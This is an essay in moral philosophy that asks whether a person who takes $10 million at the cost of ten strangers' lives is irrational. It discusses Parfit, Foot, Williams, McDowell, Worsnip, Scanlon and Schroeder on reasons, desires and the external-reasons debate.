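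Parfit expected readers to complain that the case was too bizarre to judge, so he added one closer to ordinary life. Most of us care more about the near future than the distant future. The man in Parfit's example cares equally about every day of the next twelve months and half as much about every day after that. He would choose three weeks of pain starting thirteen months from now over two weeks starting eleven months from now. It may be rational to care a little less about pain as it gets further away, but it's hard to see why pain should matter only half as much because it comes in the fifty-third week and not the fifty-second.

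The case closest to the taker's is *Within-a-Mile Altruism*. A man cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a fire or flood within the mile, but gives nothing if the victims are a mile and a quarter away. The limit reflects how much he cares about people on each side of it, and isn't a way to control his donations. Parfit calls this man irrational because a mile is an arbitrary place to stop, but he doesn't say the same of the many people who care more about their own community than about outsiders.

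In the same passage, Parfit says that having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". He notes that a theory of rationality could require everyone to care about morality and other people's needs, and could even count it as irrational to care as much about anything else as about morality. On that view the taker would be irrational, but Parfit leaves the question open.

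### From Tuesdays to strangers

A critic of the taker could still try to use the Tuesday man against her:

1. Some aims are irrational, even though they fit with everything else the person wants, because the person is ignoring a plain reason. The Tuesday man's indifference is an example.
2. The deaths of ten people are a plain reason not to take the money, and the taker ignores it.
3. So the taker's aim is irrational.

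Most of the problems are in step 2. Nearly everyone agrees that agony is a reason to avoid an operation, and the Tuesday man agrees too when the operation is on any day but Tuesday. But the taker has never thought that strangers' deaths gave her a reason to do anything.

Parfit's explanation of what is wrong with the Tuesday man makes the argument harder to extend to the taker. He says that such people care less about something because of a property that is "purely positional", such as a date or a distance, and that draws an arbitrary line. The taker also draws a line, between herself and everybody else, but it may not be arbitrary. Parfit quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that common sense takes the distinction between one individual and another to be "real and fundamental". Sidgwick didn't see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not also be fundamental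 in deciding what it is rational for a person to aim at. The taker's reason, that others will die and she will be rich, is horrible, but unlike the Tuesday man's ridiculous reason for not minding agony, it involves a difference that people have always cared about.

If irrationality consists in drawing arbitrary lines, it has little to do with how badly people treat one another. The man who pays to help flood victims, but only those within a mile of him, is irrational, while the taker who lets ten people die for money may not be. The man could become rational by no longer caring about his neighbours either.

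Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, offers a different diagnosis. A rule against arbitrary distinctions is structural, because it forbids only certain combinations of desires. A follower of Hume could accept it and still say that any desire is rational when combined with the right other desires. But suppose the Tuesday man followed the rule by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day. He would no longer be drawing an arbitrary line, but his mistake would be much worse. Chappell concludes that consistency isn't enough, and that we also have to respond to things as they merit.

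This seems right about agony, and it would remove the odd result about the altruist, because if he stopped caring about his neighbours, he would be responding to even less of the suffering around him. But that follows only if other people's suffering gives everyone a reason to care, which the taker denies. The Tuesday case therefore supports the first step of the argument but doesn't affect the second.

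If we had a general account of which aims are rational, we could apply it to the taker without relying on a comparison. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, thinks Parfit gives us little help in finding one. Parfit's main objection to the view that we should always do what is best for ourselves was that some other aims, such as achieving something or helping people, seem no less rational. Adams finds this convincing, but calls it a simple appeal to intuition, and reports Parfit's later remark that it "hardly deserves the name" of an argument.

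### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street has questioned the first step as well, arguing that someone with Future-Tuesday Indifference might not be irrational once we imagine him in detail. Chappell set out Street's two readings of the case and objected to her defence in a 2009 blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*.

On one reading, which is closest to what Parfit wrote, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is content with the operation he has booked, and on Tuesday he is horrified. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then in conflict. The earlier ones plot to make the Tuesday self suffer so that the others can avoid some lesser pain, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the plot. Chappell adds that it's almost as if a new agent took over the body every Tuesday, and that the earlier selves might be wronging him. But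 then the story closely resembles the payoff case, because Monday's man gains something by making someone else suffer. If we call him irrational for that reason, we have already assumed that it's irrational to gain by making others suffer, so we can't use him to prove it.

On Street's other reading, the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain all the time, including on Tuesdays. Perhaps because of some quirk of evolution, he goes through a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he can feel pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk touching hot coals. Since he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, booking painful operations for that day is sensible.

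Chappell replies that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So his preferences may depend on how bad the pain is for him rather than on the date. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need a man who feels pain the same way every day and cares about the date itself. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* therefore offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. In one, the operators wait until Tuesday, make him believe that it's Wednesday so that his detachment never starts, and give him intense suffering. In the other, they wait until Wednesday and give him moderate suffering. If he picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks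 the intense suffering, he no longer looks sane.

This is a good reply to the defence of Indy. A determined Humean can still say that a man who picks the intense suffering is pitiable and baffling but has made no mistake, and Chappell can answer only with the strong intuition, which most people share, that this is false. Still, it is easy to see what the taker likes about $10 million, whereas Street had to change what the Tuesday man feels to make him look reasonable. The taker's aim may be easier to understand because it is less crazy than his, or only because greed is so familiar.

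### The agony argument

Parfit's later argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), doesn't need anyone who draws strange lines. He aimed it at *subjectivism*, the view that our reasons for acting all depend on our own desires. On the versions he attacked, only present desires count, either the ones we actually have or the ones we would have now if we thought things over with all the facts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

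1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. If all reasons depend on present desires, then someone who doesn't care about her future agony, and wouldn't care after thinking it over, has no such reason.
3. So not all reasons depend on present desires.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why the argument about agony is more powerful than the traditional objection to subjectivism, which is that we have reasons to be moral even if we don't care about morality. Many subjectivists accept that some people have no reason to be moral, but it would be much harder to accept that some people have no reason to avoid agony. This advantage also limits the argument's force against someone who takes the payoff, because the traditional objection is the one that applies to her.

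Sobel grants that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony and argues that subjectivists can explain it. He and Parfit agree that a sensation is agony only if the person having it intensely dislikes it, and that such dislikes aren't responses to reasons. We just have them, as some people hate the sound of chalk. So the reason to avoid agony already depends on an attitude of the person who suffers, which is roughly what a subjectivist would expect.

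Parfit tried to block this move by arguing that a dislike isn't a desire, since we can dislike only a sensation we are having now and can't fulfil a dislike, whereas we can desire future things and fulfil those desires. Sobel replies that this only distinguishes dislikes from one desire, the desire not to be in a state that one dislikes. Dislikes could still be desires of another sort. Someone who permanently prefers one malt whisky to another, for example, doesn't fulfil that preference once and for all by drinking a glass of it. If dislikes are desires, subjectivists should trust them most, because nobody knows better what agony is like than a person in it.

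The Tuesday man will hate the pain when it comes, but on Monday he doesn't care about it. To explain why he still has a reason to act on Monday, Sobel suggests that subjectivists could accept what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. On this principle, if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help your later self get it. On Tuesday the man will have an excellent reason to want the pain to stop, so on Monday he has a reason to cancel the operation.

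Chappell doubts that this principle is in the spirit of subjectivism, at least of the kind associated with Bernard Williams, since it gives authority to something outside the agent's present point of view. It also provides only a reason to *act*, whereas Parfit claimed that we have a reason to *want* to avoid agony, and subjectivists usually take our wants as given. Finally, what the later desire is for makes no difference under the principle. If a man will one day want to be in agony, without enjoying it, or want to count blades of grass like a robot, those desires will give him reasons just as strong as an equally strong desire to avoid agony would.

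In *Responses*, Parfit answers Markovits's defense of subjectivism. He says that subjectivists can't appeal to future desires, because on their theory only present desires give us reasons. Someone might think that we ought to care about our future well-being whether or not we do, and that it consists partly in getting what we will later want. That person believes in at least one reason that doesn't depend on present desires, and so is not a subjectivist in Parfit's sense.

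Parfit adds that his main point concerns the desire to avoid agony, which nearly all of us have, and not people with weird desires. If we remember being burnt or whipped, subjectivists have to say that what we remember gives us no reason to want to avoid going through it again. Parfit thinks they can't give a good explanation of why it doesn't, and he writes that "if even agony doesn't matter, nothing matters". Markovits had suggested that a desire can be justified by belonging to a coherent web of desires, much as some philosophers think a belief can. Parfit replies that beliefs conflict when they can't all be true, whereas desires conflict only when we can't fulfil them all. If you want to save one person's life and another person's sight and can't do both, neither desire is any less justified. And our reason to want to avoid agony is surely that we would hate it, not that wanting to avoid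 it would make our desires more coherent.

By this stage Sobel and Parfit agree that the man should cancel his operation, but they disagree about whether the reason comes from what he will feel about the pain or from an objective requirement to care about his future. This difference matters for the taker. On Sobel's account, reasons pass from a person's later self to her present self, so none pass to the taker from the ten, who are other people. On Parfit's account, at least one reason applies to us whatever we now want, so we can't dismiss the idea that ten deaths give the taker a reason merely because she doesn't care about the deaths. But she can readily accept Parfit's conclusion about agony, because she already strongly wants to avoid her own.

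Chappell describes a way to argue from the taker's own agony to other people's. Asked why he shouldn't ignore pain just because it will come later, an egoist might say that pain is bad because of how it feels, which doesn't depend on when it comes. Chappell, following Parfit, points out that how it feels doesn't depend on whose pain it is either, so the same explanation should lead the egoist to care about everyone's pain. This is probably the best argument for step 2 in this group. The taker could answer that agony is bad because of how it feels, but that avoiding it is her business because she is the one who will feel it. Her explanation and Chappell's fit the case of her own agony equally well, so we can't use that case to choose between them.

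Parfit later spoke more firmly than he had in 1984. In *Responses* he gives an example of a fact that provides a decisive reason "all by itself": that an act would bring us some slight benefit in a way that would kill an innocent person. This is close to the variant in which the taker presses a button that kills the ten, although $10 million isn't a slight benefit. But he mentions the example in passing, while discussing whether an act's being wrong is a further reason against it. He seems to expect everyone to agree, and gives no argument there for someone who doubts that the taker has a decisive reason.

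### Whether ignoring a moral reason is irrational

Suppose, though, that regardless of what the taker wants, the ten deaths give her a strong reason to refuse, and she ignores it. We might still hesitate to call her irrational, and some philosophers who think rationality consists in responding to reasons have tried to explain why she isn't.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit treats irrationality as partly a matter of degree, with "irrational", like "wicked", reserved for the extreme. A desire is irrational if, given what the person believes, it is clearly and strongly contrary to reason. Desires that are less clearly or only weakly contrary to reason may merely be open to criticism. In his view, someone who puts off an hour of mild pain today even though this means an hour of agony tomorrow is irrational, but less so than the Tuesday man, because it is at least arguable that distance in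 time matters a little. By this standard, it would be hard to deny that the taker is irrational. She knows everything relevant, and if ten deaths count against taking the money at all, they presumably count heavily.

Errol Lord would not call her irrational. He holds that rationality requires us to respond only to reasons that we *possess*. To possess a reason, we must be in a position both to know the fact that constitutes it and to use our know-how about treating that fact as a reason. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, explains this with Kant's example of a shopkeeper who always charges fair prices because he wants a reputation for honesty. The shopkeeper pays close attention to what is fair, but he isn't responding to the moral reasons for fairness. On Lord's view, he lacks the competence to treat fairness as a reason in its own right. This competence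 needn't involve any beliefs about reasons. A cook can make the best pie in the world while believing that it's one of the worst, and children can respond to a reason before they have the concept of one.

As Worsnip explains, having Lord's know-how requires at least some disposition to do what the reason favours. The fact that people will die doesn't at all dispose an amoralist to leave the money, so he doesn't possess that reason and isn't irrational for ignoring it. Lord accepts this result but adds that we can still condemn an amoralist in other ways. We can "look at him funny, speak harshly to him, lock him up" and keep him out of our social circles.

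Lord's condition has the awkward consequence that a taker can avoid being irrational by giving no weight to other people's deaths. A taker who gives strangers' deaths a very small weight might let 99 people die for $10 million but not 101. She has some tendency to treat deaths as a reason, so she seems to possess the reason, and we can call her irrational for giving it too little weight. A second taker, who would let any number of people die, doesn't possess the reason under Lord's condition and so isn't irrational at all. Worsnip makes the similar but more general complaint that someone who isn't even disposed to do what her reasons support seems less rational than someone who has the disposition but fails to act on it.

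Safaei sees a different problem for theories that equate rationality with responding to reasons. A person can be good at responding to a reason without having evidence that she has it. Suppose a woman's teachers gave her convincing but misleading grounds for believing that she owes strangers nothing and ought to take the money. She is still sensitive to people in danger, and she refuses the money. If her belief and her act are both proper responses to reasons she possesses, she is fully rational on these theories, even though she acts against her own considered judgement, which most philosophers would call akrasia. Fogal and Worsnip can avoid this result because they treat coherence as a separate requirement.

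Benjamin Kiesewetter, as Worsnip describes his view, thinks a person is irrational only if her attitudes *guarantee* that she fails to respond correctly to her reasons. Attitudes guarantee this failure when no body of evidence, in any possible circumstances, could give her reasons that supported all of them together. Believing both that it is raining and that it isn't would be irrational by this test, since nothing could support both beliefs. Kiesewetter also counts Future-Tuesday Indifference as irrational, because he thinks nothing could support it. But in some circumstances a person would have good reason to take $10 million and let ten people die, for example if she needed the money to save a thousand others. So the taker's intention doesn't guarantee a failure, and Kiesewetter can call the Tuesday man irrational without saying the same of her.

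Whether her intention passes Kiesewetter's test depends on how we describe it. "To take the money" passes, but perhaps no evidence could support the intention "to let ten people die so that I can buy luxuries". Worsnip raises this problem using the example of intending to torture babies for fun, and says that Kiesewetter needs a principled way of deciding how much detail to include. He also objects that the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose we must always do what is impartially best for everyone. Then slightly favouring a relative over a stranger who would benefit a little more is wrong in every possible situation, so on Kiesewetter's view it is irrational. But starting a nuclear war would be right in some far-fetched situation, so on the same view intending to start one isn't irrational, even in a world where it would be a catastrophe.

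Worsnip's main objection to Lord and Kiesewetter concerns a man who believes that the earth is flat. He knows that scientists unanimously disagree, but he thinks they are part of a conspiracy, so nothing they say inclines him to change his mind. On Lord's account, he doesn't possess their testimony as a reason. On Kiesewetter's, his belief counts as rational because the evidence would support it in some possible world. Both therefore have to say that he isn't irrational, as must anyone who excuses climate-change deniers or people who believe in fairies on the same grounds. Worsnip thinks these are model cases of irrationality, even though the conspiracy theory makes the man's beliefs coherent.

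Lord might reply that any real flat-earther must have some faint tendency to believe scientists. Worsnip answers that most callous people probably have some faint tendency to help others, so this reply would make them irrational too. Kiesewetter has a reply that is harder to answer, because he distinguishes criticising someone as irrational from criticising them morally or for ignoring evidence. He could say that the flat-earther's belief is badly unjustified but not irrational. That would be consistent, but it would leave little disagreement about the flat-earther, and none about whether he should change his mind.

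Worsnip also compares the flat-earther with a meat-eater like Ben, who knows that eating meat adds to animals' suffering but gives that suffering no moral weight. The flat-earther knows a fact that is a decisive reason to give up his belief, but doesn't see it as one. If the animals' suffering is a decisive reason not to eat meat, the meat-eater makes the same mistake, and Worsnip argues that failing to see the reason doesn't clear either of them of substantive irrationality. He adds that the comparison also holds for an amoralist, so we can extend it to the taker. She knows about the ten deaths, and if they are a decisive reason to leave the money, she fails to see them as one. Worsnip suspects that people who make an exception for moral reasons show "anti-morality bias", since nobody objects when we call people irrational for ignoring evidence or their own future.

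A defender of the taker could say that the cases differ in what each person is trying to do. Anyone with a belief about the shape of the earth is trying to get the shape right, so the scientists' testimony bears on something the flat-earther is already doing. The taker isn't trying to do what is best for everyone. But the Tuesday man isn't trying to avoid pain on Tuesdays either, and most of us think he is irrational. So anyone who calls him irrational but not the taker can't just say that she lacks the relevant aim. It would be better to deny that the ten deaths give her a decisive reason to refuse the payoff.

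## Whether reasons depend on what the agent wants

Comparing the taker to a flat-earther works only if the ten deaths give her a reason to refuse the money. Many philosophers think they don't. On their view, a person's reasons depend on what she wants, or would want after careful thought, and the taker doesn't want the ten to live. She has terrible values, but she isn't overlooking any reason to refuse. The British philosophers Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams made the best-known cases for this view in the 1970s.

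### Morality and etiquette

Foot had once believed the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she argued in 1959 that everyone has reason to be just, because we get very little done without other people's cooperation and so need the virtues as much as working arms and legs. She acknowledged that justice can demand a great sacrifice from someone in a "tight corner", but replied that we should ask whether it is rational to be a just person, not whether each just act benefits that person. She later cited the tight corner as a reason for changing her mind.

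Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) attacks Kant's claim that moral requirements are categorical. A hypothetical imperative applies to you because you want something, or because following it would be good for you. If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train home and then learn that he isn't going home, we take it back. We don't take back a moral "should" just because someone has other plans. Kant's followers conclude that morality gives us reasons regardless of what we want.

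Foot replied that we use "should" in the same way about etiquette. You should reply in the third person to an invitation written in the third person, even if you think the rule is nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The rule still applies to this man, but he may well have no reason to follow it. So the fact that morality requires the taker to save the ten, whatever she wants, doesn't show that she has a reason to save them.

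Kantians need to explain why the moral "should" is different, and Foot didn't think anyone had done so. She suspected that people who say morality is inescapable, or that we simply have to obey it, are only expressing feelings acquired through strict teaching. We can feel that we *have* to do the right thing although there is no special kind of necessity to do it, just as someone can feel as if he is falling without believing that he is moving downwards.

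A man who sees no reason to be moral, she concluded, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She didn't think he need be irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes or do what is likely to be bad for them. Worsnip reconstructs her argument roughly like this:

1. If moral requirements gave everyone reasons, whatever they wanted, it would be irrational to violate them.
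2. It isn't necessarily irrational to violate them.
3. So moral requirements don't give everyone reasons.

The first premise needs a small change, since acting against a reason can be rational when a stronger reason outweighs it. Worsnip suggests revising the premise to the claim that violating moral requirements would *often* be irrational, whatever the person wanted.

Foot didn't think any of this made morality less worth caring about. Kant believed that people act for their own pleasure or happiness unless they act from duty, and she thought this was bad psychology. A charitable person wants other people to be well, and needs no command to help them. She compared moral people to volunteers who band together against cruelty and injustice. The citizens of Leningrad held out through the German siege, though only their own devotion kept them going and they might have lost it.

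Foot's view was in one respect less radical than it sounds, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she still thought in 1972 that self-interest gives everyone reasons, including people who don't care about their own interests. So she could have called Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays irrational, and the person who takes the payoff only wicked. But she would then have to explain why my own future pain gives me a reason to act even when I don't care about it, while ten deaths don't. Her comparison of morality with etiquette doesn't explain this, because it shows only that some rules apply to us without giving us reasons.

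### Williams and Owen Wingrave

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams argued that even a sick man has no reason to take his medicine if he doesn't care about his health and no amount of clear thinking would make him care.

Williams distinguished two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to act. On the internal reading, the claim is false unless the action connects with something in the person's existing motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. He thought that only internal claims are true. In later work he said that a person has a reason to act only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from her existing motives to the action.

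This differs from saying that we have reason to do whatever we want. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong. People can also have reasons they don't know about, if some fact they are unaware of bears on what they care about.

Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction as motives, along with desires. On his account, deliberation includes finding means to an end, working out how to fit several projects into one life, and deciding what would make for an entertaining evening when all you know is that you want to be entertained. It also includes imagining what something would be like, which can give you a new desire or remove an old one.

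The taker may have an internal reason to save the ten even though she doesn't care about them. Perhaps she has never pictured them. If she thought hard about what it is like to learn that you are going to die, and this stirred some sympathy she already has for people she knows, she might come to want to refuse. In that case she has a reason to refuse now, even if she takes the money before thinking. Many real people who would take the money are probably like this. She has no internal reason to refuse only if nothing she cares about would lead her to refuse, however well she deliberated. Williams warned that we seldom know this about anyone.

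His main example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. All Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insist that he join the army too. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motives would lead him to enlist. His family know this, so if they still tell him that there is a reason for him to enlist, they must mean it in the external sense.

Williams thought that we can truthfully call a person cruel, selfish, inconsiderate or imprudent if he isn't moved as we think he should be. But someone who insists that the person also has an external *reason* seems to want to accuse him of irrationality as well, and Williams called this suggestion "bluff". His argument has the same form as Foot's. If there were external reasons to do the right thing, people who ignored them would be irrational. But cruel and selfish people need not be irrational, so there are no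 such reasons.

The example of Owen makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Most readers side with Owen and think the family's claim is false. But someone who believes in external reasons can agree, because she can say that having ancestors who were soldiers is a poor reason for anyone to join an army, whatever he wants. If Owen's family had been begging him to pull a drowning child out of a pond, fewer readers would feel that they were bluffing.

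### Two senses of "irrational"

Worsnip objects that Foot and Williams both use "irrational" in two senses. Their arguments require that a person who ignores a strong reason is irrational. This is plausible if they mean substantive irrationality, but not if they mean structural irrationality, because a person can ignore a reason and still be perfectly coherent.

Foot and Williams also need it to be true that immoral people aren't always irrational. Foot supports this by saying that such people don't defeat their own purposes, which is a point about coherence. Her mention of acts that are bad for the agent goes a little further, but it doesn't cover reasons that come from other people's needs. Williams's remark about bluff is likewise convincing only if "irrational" means incoherent. It does seem absurd to tell a contented, clear-headed, selfish man that his attitudes conflict, but neither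 Foot nor Williams separately argues that he responds correctly to his reasons. So if "irrational" has one sense throughout, one of the two premises is either false or unsupported.

This seems right, but it only removes an argument and doesn't show that the ten deaths give the taker a reason. Someone who already shares Foot's view can still think that the deaths aren't among the taker's reasons, and that she therefore responds correctly to all the reasons she has.

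Worsnip tries to go further with the case of Ben, who wants very much to avoid doing wrong but believes that animals' suffering has no moral weight. If eating meat is in fact wrong, Ben's own desire gives him a reason not to eat it, even by Foot's and Williams's standards. Even if he has no good excuse for his mistake, there still seems to be a sense in which he isn't irrational to order a steak, since he is acting on a consistent view. We can explain this by saying that his attitudes are coherent, but not by saying that he has no reason to avoid meat, because he has one. The same explanation works for the taker. So if the taker doesn't seem irrational, we need not conclude that she has no reason to save the ten.

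Worsnip also thinks that the burden of proof lies with people who deny that there are reasons that don't depend on what the agent wants. If there are facts about what morality requires, and evidence gives people reasons to believe things whether they like it or not, then it's odd to say that only moral facts create requirements without giving people reasons. Foot could reply that the rules of etiquette do this too. That might answer the argument, but she would still have to show that morality is more like etiquette than like evidence.

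### Whether an external reason could explain what anyone does

Williams had a second argument, which is longer and relies less on what we find natural to call irrational. It starts from the idea that people sometimes act for the reasons they have. Here it is as it applies to the taker:

1. If the ten deaths are a reason for the taker to refuse the money, she could refuse it for that reason, and the reason would then be part of the explanation of her refusal.
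2. An external reason can't explain a refusal by itself, because it is supposed to exist whether or not she has any motive to refuse. She would also have to believe in it, and her belief would have to move her.
3. She must come to believe in it by thinking about the matter correctly. It isn't enough if a stirring speech plants the belief in her.
4. So if the reason exists, correct deliberation would move her to refuse, whatever motives she started with.
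5. Deliberation has to start from motives she already has. If it can take her from those to refusing, her reason was internal all along. If it can't, then correct deliberation wouldn't move her to refuse.
6. So the deaths can't be an external reason for her.

This doesn't rule out reasons that everyone has. If everybody's motives led to saving the ten, then everybody would have an internal reason to save them. Finlay (2009) points out in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that Williams later said he basically agreed with Korsgaard about this. If we all have a faculty of practical reason that would move us to help strangers when used properly, then each of us has an internal reason to help. Korsgaard and Markovits both tried to show something like this, but the taker has no such reason unless one of their attempts succeeds.

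Worsnip thinks that the longer argument also uses "correct" or rational deliberation in two senses. If deliberating rationally means making one's attitudes coherent, a believer in external reasons should reject step 4, since she never claimed that coherence alone could motivate the taker to spare the ten. If it means responding to all one's reasons, she can accept step 4 but should reject step 5, because deliberating well then includes seeing that there is a reason to do something and becoming motivated by it. Anyone who insists that this requires an earlier motive is assuming that there are no external reasons.

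Finlay reaches a similar verdict on the common reading of the argument. He distinguishes four versions, which differ over what it means for a reason to be *able* to move someone and over what counts as part of her existing motives.

| | Motives are desires and similar attitudes | Motives include any disposition to be moved |
|---|---|---|
| The reason would move her if she were ideally rational | Assumes that reason can only work from existing desires | Assumes that her actual dispositions limit what would move her if she were ideally rational |
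| The reason would move her after sound deliberation | Depends on an unproved theory of motivation, and gives no good ground for tying reasons to deliberation | Simply asserts at the start that there are no external reasons |

One theory of motivation holds that beliefs never motivate action without a desire. Jay Wallace has objected that whether reflection alone can produce a new motive is an empirical question, which philosophers can't settle by argument alone. Even if every action requires a desire, that desire might arise during deliberation.

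Worsnip and Finlay show that, on all of these readings, Williams failed to refute external reasons. But Finlay doesn't think Williams's argument was that bad. He interprets it as a proposal about what the word "reason" means. To believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. On this interpretation, the argument doesn't rest on any claim about what rational people are like, so distinguishing two kinds of rationality doesn't answer it. Finlay also cites a later remark in which Williams agreed that "irrational" was the wrong word to put at the centre of the argument. Williams still insisted that when we make a claim about somebody's reasons, we should be saying something special about *her*, not just applying a general judgement to her.

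An opponent can reject this definition. When I say that the ten deaths are a reason for the taker to refuse, I seem to mean that they count against taking the money, not that she would refuse if she deliberated well. The Wingraves presumably meant something similar. Williams would ask what "counting against" amounts to if it isn't a fact about how she would deliberate. That is hard to answer, but it is no easier to say what "wrong" or "cruel" amounts to, and Williams was willing to call people cruel.

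### Conversion and upbringing

John McDowell's reply to Williams, *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), prompted the concession about the word "irrational". McDowell accepts that a person who comes to believe in an external reason should come to see things correctly, but he denies that she must get there by reasoning. Some people learn to see what matters through a good upbringing. Those who did not have one may need something more like a conversion, which no argument from their existing motives could produce.

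Learning to appreciate music suggests how this could work. A man who finds string quartets boring may come to hear what is going on in them, perhaps because he falls in love with a cellist. Nobody argued him into it, and his earlier tastes didn't commit him to it, but he can still naturally say that the music was worth listening to all along. The taker might change in the same way after nursing a dying friend. If she then sees strangers' deaths as something to prevent, McDowell can say that she has noticed a reason that was there before.

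Williams had already allowed for some of this, writing that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. So if the friend's death awakens a sympathy the taker already had, Williams could say that she had an internal reason. They disagree about a taker whose motives contain nothing for the experience to build on.

McDowell's account also needs a way to tell conversion from corruption. People also join death squads after overwhelming experiences, and say that they finally see clearly. McDowell would answer that they don't, because their new beliefs about other people are false. This is a fair answer from someone who already knows which way of seeing is correct, but it gives the taker no grounds for thinking that she is the one who needs to change.

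McDowell had made a related reply to Foot in 1978. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) defends this earlier view, on which moral reasons don't depend on the agent's desires and, contrary to Kantians, don't need a foundation in pure reason. On this view, moral requirements also "silence" other considerations. A good person offered the taker's choice wouldn't feel torn between the ten lives and the yacht, because in that situation the yacht wouldn't seem to her to be a reason at all. *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* (Cadilha 2019) objects that McDowell's picture of practical rationality is too intellectual and doesn't fit the empirical evidence. Many decent people would find $10 million very tempting, but McDowell is describing an ideal and can accept that few people live up to it.

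### Missing a reason without being irrational

If McDowell is right, the taker fails to see something. T. M. Scanlon agrees, but thinks we should say so without calling her irrational. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he reserves "irrational" for people who fail to respond as their own judgements about reasons require. A weak-willed person who takes the money while judging that she ought to refuse is irrational in this sense, but the taker is not, because she makes no such judgement. Scanlon holds that she may still fail to see reasons she has, and that this is a fault in her.

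He supports this with an example from Williams's later work. A man treats his wife badly, and when people tell him he has a reason to be nicer to her, he says he doesn't care. Williams denied that the man need have any such reason, but was willing to call him ungrateful, selfish and brutal, among other things. Scanlon replied that anyone who uses these words is already accusing the man of a deficiency. To call a man inconsiderate, for example, is to say that he fails to take account of things he should. If so, Williams had accepted most of what his opponents wanted to say.

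Foot's comparison gives Williams a way to resist this. If I eat peas off my knife, you may be right to call me uncouth, even though I have no reason to stop. So a word of criticism doesn't always imply that the person is missing a reason. But some words do imply this. If you call me gullible, you mean that I ignored grounds for doubt. "Cruel" seems to me closer to "gullible" than to "uncouth", because we call people cruel for what they fail to see in someone else's pain. Still, someone who thinks the taker has no reason to save the ten can keep using "cruel" to say how much harm she is willing to do, and we can't refute him by appealing to the word's meaning alone.

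Scanlon's disagreement with Worsnip looks mostly verbal. Worsnip would call the taker substantively irrational for ignoring a decisive reason, while Scanlon would call her insensitive to it. They agree that her attitudes are coherent, and they can also agree that something has gone wrong in how she responds to the ten deaths. Foot in 1972 and Williams deny the second point.

### Desires that anyone would have

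We have been assuming that if reasons depend on desires, a sufficiently callous person will have no reason to help anyone. Mark Schroeder questions this in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). In his example, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. The obvious explanation is that they want different things, and Schroeder thinks desires ultimately explain all our reasons. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that he argues for this from what explains people's reasons, rather than from a theory of what can move people to act, as Humeans often do.

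On his account, a fact is a reason for you to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something you desire. The action need only make what you want slightly more likely. The desire is a background condition and isn't part of the reason. If you help a woman who has fallen over, your reason is that she needs help, and you need not be thinking about your own desires.

If some action would promote, at least a little, whatever anybody might want, then everyone who wants anything has a reason to do it. Losing one desire wouldn't remove the reason, because any other desire would support it just as well. Having true beliefs may be an example, since almost any project goes better if you aren't mistaken about the world. Schroeder suggests that moral reasons could be universal in the same way. The taker would then have these reasons even if she didn't care about strangers, because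 her desire for a house by the sea would be enough to give them to her.

On Schroeder's view, such a reason could be weighty even though its connection with what the taker wants is faint. It sounds very weak, because ten strangers can do so little for her house. But Schroeder denies that a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire is or how much the action promotes it. He holds, roughly, that it depends on how much weight it is correct to give the reason in deliberation, and that further reasons, shared by everyone who deliberates, determine what is correct.

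Schroeder's account of weight won't help if the ten people's survival has no connection to what the agent wants. One of them might grow up to build her house, but another might outbid her for the land. It's hard to see why their survival should make her more likely to get what she wants, when refusing the money makes it much less likely. The problem is worse for Gibbard's Caligula, who wants everyone else to suffer, because saving the ten would frustrate the desire that is supposed to explain his reason to save them. Schroeder could reply that Caligula also wants other things, and he warns against trusting our sense that somebody has no reason at all. But he has shown only how a theory based on desires could give everyone moral reasons, and he still needs to explain how it gives everyone a reason to save the ten. Foot and Williams ought to take such an explanation seriously, since they could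 accept it without believing in external reasons.

### Foot's second change of mind

By then, Foot no longer believed what she had written in 1972. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) and a last essay published in 2004, she argued that moral considerations give everyone reasons. The 2004 essay discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who was sentenced to death for refusing to join the SS. He wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience. Foot asked which theory of rational choice could make sense of his refusal. It was hardly in his interest, and she didn't want its rationality to depend on his having no strong desire to live. She counted it against a theory if it made his choice look doubtfully rational.

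In her late work, Philippa Foot follows an argument by Warren Quinn. People usually think of practical rationality as a kind of master virtue, with authority over how we live. But if it is only skill in getting what we want, then a person with vile desires is rationally required to pursue them well, and Quinn didn't see why such a skill should have so much authority. Foot decided she had been wrong to settle what rationality is first and then ask whether morality met that standard. She now starts from what a good human will is like and lets that help determine what counts as rational.

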